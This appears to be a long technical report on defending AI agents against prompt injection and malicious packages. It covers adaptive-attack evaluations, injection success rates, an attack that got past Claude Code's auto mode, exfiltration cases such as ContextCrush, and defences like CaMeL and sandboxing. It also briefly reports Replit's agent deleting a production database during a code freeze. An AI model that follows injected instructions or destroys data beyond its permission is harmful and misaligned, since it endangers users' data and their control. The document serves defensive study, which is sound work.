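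AgentDojo places the attacker's text where a tool will return it, for instance in a bill the agent has been asked to pay. After the run, it checks the simulated bank account to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether money went to the attacker. This is more reliable than judging the agent's final message, since an agent can describe its work incorrectly. Checking both outcomes also exposes models that look safe only because they fail at everything, a weakness of the 2026 tool-poisoning study by Shaikh and Montaruli.

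Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks aimed at new defences, but many developers of defences ran only the attacks that come with it, which is much less work.

### Why fixed test attacks overstate protection

A developer who tests a defence against a fixed list of attacks can adjust it until those attacks fail, then publish an attack success rate near zero. A real attacker words the attack after the defence is in place and can reword it if it fails.

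*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Its authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences included marking, training and detectors, and most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

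The researchers attacked each of the 12 defences adaptively, using the defended model's response to each attempt to write the next one. They automated this with several methods, including reinforcement learning and random search, and also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, and the contestants beat all of them.

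These attackers could make many attempts and see the results, whereas a stranger who files an issue may get one try and never learn why it failed. This difference matters for a private agent with secret instructions, but much less for a coding agent that anyone can install, because an attacker can practise on a copy until an attack works and then use it once. Cline's triage workflow was public, and Khan could try out his attack in a repository of his own.

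The 12 defences also predate the current models, so the 90 per cent figure does not estimate how often an attack on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would succeed. The paper's lasting contribution is the methodological point that a low attack success rate means little unless the reader knows whether the attacker could respond to the defence.

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its models on new attacks instead of a fixed list. Anthropic tests its models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Its small model Haiku 5.5 largely matched its frontier models in these tests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

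### Rates for models released in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes two kinds of injection test. In the first, GPT-Red wrote the attacks. In the second, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, and used 1,810 attacks from contests earlier that year.

VentureBeat reported Claude's results from Anthropic's February system card for Opus 4.6 and, later, from its May card for Opus 4.8. In July, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack agents in Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides whether an action may go ahead without the user's approval. Willison quotes Anthropic's summary of the results. A month later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode, which Crosley describes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

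| Model and setting | Attack | What the rate counts | Extra safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Repeated injections | 200 attempts | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Repeated injections | One attempt | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Repeated injections | Any success within 200 attempts | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Repeated injections | Any success within 200 attempts | On | 57.1% |
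| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Injections in 129 test environments | Each attempt | Off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Injections in 129 test environments | Each attempt | On | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Written by GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written by GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's contest attacks | Any success within 15 attempts | On | 8.5% |
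| Claude Opus 5, auto mode | 72 scenarios unknown to Anthropic | 720 attempts | On | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, auto mode | Built by Rehberger for this product | Five runs in each of three set-ups | On | 60–80% |

The success rate of attacks depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in a restricted coding environment, but almost four-fifths of the attacks eventually succeeded in a graphical interface, where the model works from the screen as a person would. Most of the later Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness was also in graphical computer use. A team should therefore look for the rate in the setting it plans to use, because an average over all settings can hide a serious weakness in one of them.

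Safeguards can matter more than the model. In the browser tests, they reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent. They were much less effective for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, where more than half of the attacks still succeeded within 200 attempts. Model developers often apply these safeguards only in their own products, so a team that calls the same model through its own framework may not have them.

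In OpenAI's tests, attacks by GPT-Red succeeded about one-eighteenth as often against Astra as against its predecessor, Sol. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so this test mainly measures resistance to a familiar attacker. Gray Swan's attacks are better evidence because they came from outside OpenAI. They succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time against Sol and 8.5 per cent against Astra, a smaller improvement. But the contests that produced these attacks took place before Astra's release, so the contestants could not adapt their attacks to it.

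Sol's results also depend heavily on the design of the test. OpenAI built a simulated message board with posts that encouraged agents to disclose private information or approve illicit access, then gave the models an unrelated browsing task. Sol followed the posts in 52 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as a test of communication between agents, but the posts were much like an injection because they were outside text that carried instructions. The researchers had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, which helps to explain why the rate is so far above 3.77 per cent.

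Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, without production safeguards, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test included. It also warns that in some circumstances the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. The figures for Opus 5 are a reasonable guide to Opus 5.5's general resistance to injection. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes them from the July card. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2 per cent of single attempts and 2.0 per cent of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

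The 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and the 8.5 per cent for Astra are not directly comparable, because Anthropic and OpenAI did not run the same test. Anthropic's card reports a rate of 20.0 per cent for Sol within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's reports 27.0 per cent, so the sets of attacks or the settings must have differed. If Astra improved on Sol by the same proportion in Anthropic's version, it would score about 6 per cent, still roughly three times the rate for Opus 5. This is a guess, and a team choosing between the two should test both itself. The ranking of models can also change between tests. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, the smaller GPT-5.6 models Terra and Luna resisted slightly better than Sol, but they did worse on Gray Swan's benchmark.

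The last two rows of the table look contradictory, since both concern Opus 5 in auto mode. Trajectory Labs ran each of its 72 scenarios ten times, and no attempt succeeded. If all 720 attempts were independent, this would be good evidence that the true success rate was below about 0.4 per cent. But ten runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way. If each scenario counts as a single trial, the result only makes success rates above about 4 per cent unlikely, and only for scenarios like those the company chose.

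Rehberger looked for one chain of steps that would work against this product, and found it. His attack succeeded in three of five runs, and a second version succeeded in three of five and four of five. He stresses that these samples are too small to give a general attack success rate, but they do show that the rate of zero did not extend to attacks outside the test, as Nasr and colleagues would have predicted. Willison wrote of Anthropic's claims that he would love to believe the company had solved the problem. The evidence so far supports only the narrower conclusion that the newest models stop most known attacks, and that a skilled person with time to experiment can still find a new one.

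### From one attempt to many

Anthropic said in 2025 that even a 1 per cent success rate against an adaptive attacker was a meaningful risk, PYMNTS reports. The risk grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The chance reaches 50 per cent after 69 attempts.

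Real attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that older model. One attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, ten attempts 33.6 per cent and 100 attempts 63 per cent. Independent attempts would have produced about 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. (That the result for 100 attempts matches the previous example is a coincidence, because the rate for a single attempt was almost five times as high.)

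This is probably because the average combines easy and hard scenarios. In an extreme case, an average of 1 per cent could mean that attacks always work in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others. An attacker who tried each scenario once would then be certain to succeed, but 100 attempts in one of the hard scenarios would all fail. Resending the same text also adds little if the model tends to respond the same way.

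The formula underestimates the chance of a successful attack when the attacker learns from each failure. Defenders can lower that chance by noticing early attempts and blocking the attacker, but only if somebody reads the logs. The formula is therefore a rough guide to how risk grows with repeated attempts. Where a developer publishes a measured rate for 15 or 100 attempts, a team should use that instead.

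Attackers can also send one text to many agents. If 10,000 agents read a malicious page and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of following its instructions, the expected number of compromised agents is 20. This average holds even if the outcomes are not independent, but the actual number may then be far from 20, because agents that run the same model with the same settings may nearly all ignore the instructions or nearly all follow them.

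### Testing an agent with its own tools

A published rate describes how the developer's test agent behaved with its own tools and settings. A team needs to test its own agent, which it can do without writing anything dangerous.

The tester should start by listing every field that an outsider can fill in and the agent can read. These include issue titles, form entries, file names, error messages and container image labels. The vulnerable field in Cline's case was an issue title, which a reviewer could easily dismiss as too short to matter.

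The tester then works in a copy of the system with invented data and fake keys. They plant an instruction in each field with a harmless, visible result, such as creating an empty file with an unusual name, and give the agent its normal task. If the file appears, the agent has followed text from an outsider. The instruction should also tell the agent to use a second tool that the task does not need, because injections become harmful by triggering such tools.

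The tester should rewrite failed attempts based on what the agent did, and repeat each version several times. Someone who did not build the defence will usually do this better, since they have no reason to stop early. The tester should keep results separate for each field and tool, so that the average does not hide a weak combination. They also have to run the same tasks without planted text, to check that the agent can still do its work with the defences in place. The whole test needs repeating after any change of model, framework or safeguards.

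If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. The team can use such a result to choose between two models or to check that a new detector helps, but should not use it to justify giving the agent more access.

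## Limiting what a misled agent can do

No review, scanner or model stops every attack. A team therefore has to assume that some malicious code will run, or that its agent will follow an attacker's instructions, and limit the damage in advance. The potential damage depends on what the agent can read, what it can change and where it can send data.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The GitHub MCP attack depended on all three, and this kind of theft fails if any one is missing.

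The ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook. Any tool that makes web requests can leak data, including one that loads an image or shows the user a link to click, because the address itself can contain the stolen data. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by blocking the route the data took out. They can do this in their own products but cannot protect a user who connects tools from several suppliers.

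Noma, which sells protection for agents, analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. Help Net Security reports that half of the servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted content and had access to sensitive data. The figure leaves out servers that couldn't communicate externally, but it probably understates the risk for a team that runs several servers, because one server can supply a capability that another lacks. In an attack called ContextCrush, a developer asked Cursor for coding help and the agent fetched documentation from a poisoned library. Hidden instructions in the documentation told the agent to read local files and copy their contents into a GitHub issue that the attacker controlled.

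The sample coding agent has all three capabilities. It can read private source code and the cloud key, it reads some issues written by strangers, and its shell can contact any address on the internet.

| Capability removed | How the team removes it | Work lost | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Run the agent on a machine that holds only public code and no cloud key | Deploying test builds and all work on private code | Damage the public code |
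| Untrusted content | Disconnect the tracker and the web, and let the agent read only what the team has written | Investigating outside bug reports, reading online documentation | Get in through a malicious package or add-on |
| A way to send data out | Block all network access except to the model provider, and disconnect the tracker | Commenting on issues, installing packages, deploying | Delete or alter files |

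A team that needs the agent to do all of these tasks can remove a different capability for each one. To have the agent investigate a stranger's report, someone can paste the report into a session with no network access or cloud key. A separate session for deploying builds can have the key but no connection to the tracker. Text from the earlier session may still reach the later one through the agent's memory or a file it wrote, so the team has to clear the memory and review the changes between sessions.

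### Damage without an outward channel

The trifecta describes theft, but an agent can also destroy data without sending anything anywhere. Noma found that the ability to change data was the most common risk in both MCP servers and skills. During a code freeze, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database with records on more than 1,200 executives, with no attacker involved. In another case, someone used a malicious pull request to add instructions to Amazon Q's VS Code extension, telling the agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources.

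Without network access, the sample agent could still delete a developer's unsaved work or write something harmful into the project for a person to run later. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that adds an import for a malicious package, which the developer installs when the build fails. Teams therefore need backups that the agent's credentials cannot reach, and a person should read the agent's changes before anyone runs them outside its restricted environment.

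### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The sample team could replace its cloud key with one that can deploy to the test environment and do nothing else. In the GitHub MCP attack, a token limited to the public repository would have kept the agent from accessing the private one, however the model interpreted the issue.

Narrow credentials limit what both malicious code and a misled model can do, because the service that accepts the credential enforces the limit. Either can still misuse the access that remains. For example, either can use a key for deploying test builds to deploy a malicious one.

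Giving a token an expiry time mostly helps against malicious code, because someone who steals a one-hour token has at most an hour to use it. It does less against a misled model, which acts during the session, while the token is still valid. The benefit disappears if the machine can request new tokens without a password, as the `agent-framework` stealer tried to do on Azure. The team should remove that ability from any machine where the agent does not need it.

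Narrow credentials take time to set up, and some tasks will fail because a permission is missing. A team in a hurry may then grant far more access than the agent needs, so every few months someone should compare the permissions it has with the ones it uses.

### Separate agents for separate trust levels

A team can give untrusted content to one agent and powerful tools to another. In the sample system, a reading agent could read new issues but have no tools or private data. A working agent with shell access would receive only the reading agent's answer.

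Using a separate model to read untrusted files restrains a misled model only if the reader's answer has a fixed form. If the reader writes a free-text summary, the summary can pass an injected instruction on to the agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no when asked whether it is an invoice. An attacker could still get a malicious file wrongly included, but could not use it to make the agent open other files.

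For bug reports, the reader might return a severity from one to five and the name of an existing source file. The working agent would then not receive the steps to reproduce the bug, which are often the most useful part of a report.

Separating two agents does little against malicious code if both run under the same account on the same laptop, because a bad package in one can read everything the other can. Separation helps if they run on different machines or in different containers, with different credentials.

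### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment, such as a container or virtual machine, that limits which files a program can open and what it can connect to. It is the main protection against malicious code, but only if the code runs inside it. On the sample laptop, a sandbox around the shell tool alone would leave the framework and the local file server with the developer's full access. The team should run the whole agent inside the sandbox, along with its packages and local servers, and share only the project folder with it. Code in the sandbox then cannot read the key in the home directory.

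A sandbox also restrains a misled model that tries to open files or run commands, but it does not limit what the agent does through tools it is allowed to use. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. A remote MCP server runs elsewhere, so the sandbox does not confine it.

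Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that a sandbox doesn't make a database agent any less useful. They expect a coding agent to become significantly less useful if it can consult only trusted documentation and code. Since that loss comes from restricting sources, a team can get most of the benefit by limiting file access first and deciding about sources separately.

### Outbound network rules

Outbound network rules let an agent's machine contact only the addresses on a list. They apply to both malicious code and a misled model. The `agent-framework` stealer sent its results to a public service that records web requests. Few agents need that service, so a short list would have blocked the transfer.

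The rules are weaker when attackers use an address that the agent needs. The malicious versions of Nx uploaded stolen data to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts, and most developers would have GitHub on their list. ForcedLeak sent data out in the URL of an image, using a domain that was still on Salesforce's list of permitted sites. Someone has to remove old entries, and where possible the rule should name an account or repository as well as a domain.

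DNS lookups need restricting too, because 0DIN's demonstration fetched its code from a DNS record without contacting a suspicious website. The team should enforce the rules outside the agent's machine or sandbox, where malware cannot switch them off. The rules are most likely to disrupt daily work by making package installations fail, which an internal mirror avoids.

### Human approval and fatigue

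Requiring a user to approve an agent's actions can stop a misled model from emailing the wrong person or deleting a database, as long as the user understands the request. It does not stop malicious code, which does not go through the agent's approval dialog.

Users often have difficulty judging whether an agent's action is safe to approve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that many users could not judge a shell command, and that an attacker could easily build a harmful action from innocent-looking ones. Even a vigilant user may miss data hidden in an email as non-printing characters. In the first tool-poisoning demonstration, Cursor's dialog did not show the stolen key.

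People also stop reading when they get too many requests. CaMeL's developers list this fatigue among the limits of their system, described below. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Invariant Labs suspected that many users choose "always allow". These expert opinions and the anecdote make a convincing case that fatigue exists, but they do not show how often a tired user approves a harmful action.

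In 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which asks users fewer questions, the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Rehberger's attack showed that this mode can fail, so a team that uses it should keep its other limits in place.

Tallam and Miller suggest matching approval requirements to the risk of each action. The agent could read open data after an automatic check. It would need a quick confirmation to make a change to the user's own files that untrusted data had influenced. Emails, payments and other actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders would need full checks and a stronger form of approval. The sample agent, for instance, might run tests without asking the user but need the stronger approval before posting a public comment.

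### How CaMeL traces one request

A person who approves an email usually cannot tell which document its contents came from or who supplied the address. Information-flow control tracks this in software by attaching labels to data and copying them to everything derived from that data. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which limit who may receive the data, from integrity labels, which record how far its source can be trusted.

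Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind for agents. It builds on Willison's proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. In an example Willison retells, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

The planning model receives the request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and emails it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line.

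When the program needs the address, the interpreter gives the notes to the second model, which has no tools and may return only text formatted as an email address. The interpreter stores the result, labels it as coming from the notes, and never passes it to the planning model.

Suppose an attacker has added text to the notes. An instruction to send the payroll file as well has no effect, because the program contains no such step. But the second model may follow an instruction to replace Bob's address with the attacker's, and an agent with two models and no labels would then send the document there. CaMeL's interpreter checks a policy before it calls the email tool. The policy might require that the recipient is already known and allowed to read the document. If the recipient fails this check, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

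Bob's real address may also be unknown, and then the user gets the same question. CaMeL therefore still relies on human approval, but only when the policy cannot settle the matter. Someone also has to write those policies and keep them up to date for every tool.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Reports of CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it eliminates nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67 per cent, but their citation for CaMeL leads to a different paper. In a rerun reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own defence, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test set-up, which may have lowered CaMeL's score.

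Some of the variation comes from whether the testers switched on the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completes about half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks as without them. Without the checks, an attacker still cannot add steps to the plan but can replace Bob's address. A high completion rate measured without policies therefore applies to a weaker defence than the one in the example.

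In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. The team also ran CaMeL without policies.

### Attacks outside CaMeL's guarantee

CaMeL trusts the user's request. If the user pastes in text from a malicious website, the planning model treats it as part of the request. In the formal description by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the planning model also trusts tool descriptions. A poisoned description from an MCP server could then change the plan, so CaMeL does not remove the need to read tool lists. It also does not restrain a malicious package, whose code runs without passing through the interpreter.

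An attacker can also change the content of a text without triggering any action. Tallam and Miller describe a PDF with a hidden instruction for the reader to forward the file to an outside address. If the agent's summary repeats that instruction, a person may forward the file even though the agent could not.

Other leaks come from the way the program runs. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it in a step that depends on secret data. Garby and colleagues show that if the program skips the step, the variable keeps its old value and public label, even though the unchanged value now reveals something about the secret. They also found that CaMeL retries failed plans in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover. Whether an attempt was blocked can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough repetitions can reveal all of it. An attacker who cannot write the plan has to wait for one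 that has such a weakness, so these leaks are probably a smaller worry for most teams than a falsified summary.

CaMeL's protection can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user, so it added an email to an outside address.

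The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data separately. No tested attack succeeded against it. It completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models. The same separation applies to the reading and working agents in the sample system, even without CaMeL.

### Simpler designs and newer ones

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. Their paper offers six ways to achieve this. CaMeL, a demanding version of the idea, uses the fifth.

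| Design pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still change | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool output | Everything not on the list |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | The content of a call, such as an email's text | Tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds |
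| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about that one document | Tasks that cannot be split up this way |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted values without seeing them | The values, such as an address | Tasks where the planner must understand the content |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program before any outside data arrives | The values, unless policies check them | Tasks that the planner cannot express as a program in advance |
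| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The search that the request leads to | Answers that respond to details of the request |

The right design depends on the agent's job. An email assistant loses little capability with a fixed plan, because messages from outsiders should rarely decide which actions it takes. A coding agent loses much more under the safest design the paper considers for it, which shows the agent only a formal list of a library's functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most and no explanations or examples. These judgements come from worked cases, not experiments, but they are consistent with CaMeL's low completion rates when its policies are on.

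Several 2026 systems try to recover some of the lost usefulness. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose data tracking comes with a machine-checked proof. With its checks always on, it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. This suggests that usefulness need not be halved, although the result covers only one group of tasks.

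*APPA* (2026) gives a blocked agent a recovery plan, which is a permitted way to continue. In tests without these plans, the agent still resisted every attack but completed only 35.0 per cent of tasks on one benchmark. Teams testing such systems should check what happens after an action is blocked, because users will be tempted to switch the protection off if the agent simply stops.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work from the screen by having the planner write a complete plan, with branches, before it sees anything. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies as "temporally local" and adds temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of steps. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) modelled multi-agent systems and found that giving sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the loss of usefulness.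 Adding agents also kept labels from spreading, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of their number.

Tracking data also costs money, because a second model has to read the untrusted text. Browser agents using *SPIDES* (2026) cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without it. Doubling the cost is easier to accept for an agent that makes payments than for one that answers thousands of routine questions.

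For the sample team, flow control makes the most sense for a narrow, repeated job such as deploying a build, where someone can write the policy once. For general coding, narrow credentials and a sandbox are a better start because they block less of the agent's work and, unlike CaMeL, also limit what malicious packages can do.

### The April 2026 government guidance

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The NSA, one of the six, released it on 30 April, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, partners release agentic AI guidance*.

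The agencies ask that each agent have its own identity and keys, with access only to the resources and operations its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. Credentials that expire when the job ends should replace long-lived passwords and keys. The system should check permission at every request, because a decision made at start-up may be out of date by the time an attacker exploits it. Agents must not be able to change their own privileges. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

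The guidance gives the example of a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's own identity. Teams should therefore log the tool and the input that led to each action, as well as the agent's name.

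For third-party components, the agencies recommend using trusted sources, keeping a registry of approved components, and maintaining and regularly checking a list of permitted tools and versions. They also refer buyers to guidance on the software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a product. Like pinning, a list of exact versions gives little control over a remote server.

The agencies do not rank their recommendations or report how well each one works, so a small team has a long list and no obvious starting point. They are much clearer that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The sample agent has a full shell and a cloud key on every developer's laptop, so it would not meet that standard until the team had moved the key and confined the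 shell.

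## Responding to a compromised package or plugin

Limits on an agent's access reduce what a malicious package or skill can do, but a team still has to clean up after one has run. In two attacks on npm packages in 2026, cancelling the stolen credentials first, as many people would, could have destroyed files on the victim's machine.

In May, TeamPCP attacked TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) describes a background service that tested the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds and deleted the user's home directory if GitHub rejected it. In August, a worm with a similar service spread through the packages `keyv` and `cacheable`. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, explains that this service ran whatever command the attacker had supplied, so nobody could predict the damage.

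Python users may face the same risk. OSV's *MAL-2026-5324* (2026) describes a credential stealer in `pyphetools` that runs whenever Python starts. Corgea adds that the code seems to contain a threat to wipe the user's data if the malware finds an invalid GitHub token.

LiteLLM's instructions don't mention such a trap and put replacing credentials first. But responders rarely know in the first hour what kind of malware they have. Credential-stealing malware that is still running can steal the new credentials too.

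### Isolate the machine

The team should disconnect the machine from every network but leave it switched on. Marinho points out that without a connection, the service never receives GitHub's rejection, so it doesn't trigger. The malware also can't send anything more. Switching the machine off would erase its memory, which may hold evidence that is not on the disk.

Nobody should start Python, pip or the agent on the machine until someone has examined it. A `.pth` file would run the stealer again, and a hook in the agent's settings could do the same.

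Colleagues need these instructions at once, because one of them may cancel a token after reading the news. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes the software company's response to the May attack. The company first told all its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop processes on their own machines. It then scanned every computer through its device-management software, which was faster and more reliable than asking people to check. Infinum found no infected machine, so it never had to try the later steps of its plan.

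### Preserve the evidence

The next step is to copy the machine's memory and disk before deleting anything. The service in the August attack removed its own files after 24 hours, according to Marinho. One of those files recorded when the service started, which helps date the infection.

Investigators should work on a copy and read suspicious files as plain text. They should not open the project folder in a code editor or ask an agent to examine it, because the August attacker had also put hooks in the source repository. Marinho warns that the hooks could infect the computer of a security engineer who cloned the repository just to investigate it.

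Many build machines are used for only one job. Help Net Security reports that Paulsen of Coder recommends deleting build environments after each job because this leaves less for malware to steal. Deletion also destroys evidence, so pipelines should send their logs to another system while the job is running.

### Find out which versions ran, and when

Lock files, build logs, container images and internal mirrors can show where a bad version went. The team should check for indirect dependencies too, because few victims of the August attack had installed `keyv` themselves. It usually arrived through the code checker ESLint.

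Responders need to check search scripts before relying on them. LiteLLM offers two contributed scripts that search build logs for the compromised versions. By default they cover 08:00 to 12:44 UTC, although LiteLLM says installations until 16:00 may be affected. A user who changed only the date would miss installations in the last three hours. The scripts also treat a log that no longer exists as one without a match, so "no matches found" may mean the log has expired.

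Searching for file names from one release can miss the next, as with the two malicious versions of Microsoft's `agent-framework`. Read shows that both sent their results to the same address, so searching network logs for that address would have found either one.

By Marinho's count, the August worm had reached more than 440 packages and 2,000 versions within about a day, and fixed lists went out of date within hours. The team should also look for signs that don't depend on a name, such as any unexplained `.pth` file, start-up service or agent hook. It should find out who opened an infected repository as well as who installed a package.

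### Revoke access, including tokens already issued

The team should use a clean machine to revoke old credentials, which may still work after new ones are issued. Marinho and Snyk both put package-publishing tokens first, because a worm uses them to infect other people's packages. GitHub and cloud credentials come next. Snyk's list also includes any secret in Claude Code's session histories, which the TanStack malware collected.

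Both sources recommend removing the trap before revoking any tokens. This order gives the attacker more time to use what they stole. An isolated machine can't receive GitHub's rejection of a revoked token, so a team that has isolated and copied every affected machine could reasonably revoke first and clean up afterwards. The remaining danger is an infected machine that the team hasn't found.

Tokens usually keep working until they expire, even after the team replaces the password or key behind them, because cloud services typically check only a token's signature and expiry time. If the provider can't cancel a token sooner, the team can remove permissions from the account or machine identity the token represents. How quickly this takes effect depends on the service.

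Anyone who can run code on a build system that can request tokens can get a new one, so the build system is itself a credential. In the TanStack attack, malicious code read a publishing token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions in six minutes. Replacing stored passwords would not have blocked this method, because the attacker had not stolen one. The team has to suspend the build system's permission to obtain tokens, find out how outside code got in, and fix the cause before restoring that permission.

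Snyk recommends limiting publishing rights to one named workflow and branch. That is sensible, but it would not have stopped this attack, because the token came from TanStack's real release workflow on its main branch.

The `durabletask` case shows what may happen when a response is incomplete. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) offers three explanations for the second attack, 17 days after the first, though none has been established. The contributor's credentials may never have been fully replaced, the contributor may have been infected again by opening a malicious repository, or the attacker may have used someone else's token and forged the author's name.

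### Rebuild the machine

Returning to a clean version only replaces the package. IT-Administrator reports that the stealer in `agent-framework` was active only while its files remained in `site-packages`. Deleting them would stop it, but the attacker might already have the credentials. The TanStack malware had copied itself elsewhere and could keep running after the package was removed.

Microsoft tells affected `agent-framework` users to rebuild their environments completely and replace every credential accessible from them, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. Marinho gives the same advice for build machines and for any computer where malicious code definitely ran, because a list of known traces may be incomplete.

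The rebuild should start from a clean system image and a lock file made before the attack. LiteLLM compared earlier releases with its source code and published their hashes, which users can check their copies against. The team also has to clear build caches and internal mirrors. TanStack's poisoned cache sat unused for nearly eight hours before the release workflow loaded it.

If a malicious skill contained only text and the agent had no way to run code or edit files, clearing the agent's memory and settings may be enough. An agent with a shell tool could have run anything, so its machine needs the full rebuild.

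### Check what the stolen credentials reached

The attacker may have used the stolen credentials on systems that never ran the malware. Responders have to review cloud logs, repositories and package registries from the first possible infection until the credentials were revoked, looking for new accounts, keys, releases and workflows. The TanStack malware added a workflow to every repository it could reach, and this workflow sent out the repository's build secrets whenever someone pushed a change.

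Names, dates and status messages can mislead the reviewer. Some of the malware's commits impersonated Anthropic's Claude, so a team that uses Claude might have mistaken them for its own agent's work. The malicious `durabletask` commit was dated 2020, which would hide it from anyone who sorted by commit date. GitHub's record of when the change arrived is more reliable. TanStack's two release runs both failed and skipped the official publishing step, but the malicious packages had still been published.

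### Instructions that return after the clean-up

Agents give malware more places to persist. Installed copies of a skill keep working after the registry removes it, as happened in the skills.sh campaign, so the team has to find and delete each copy.

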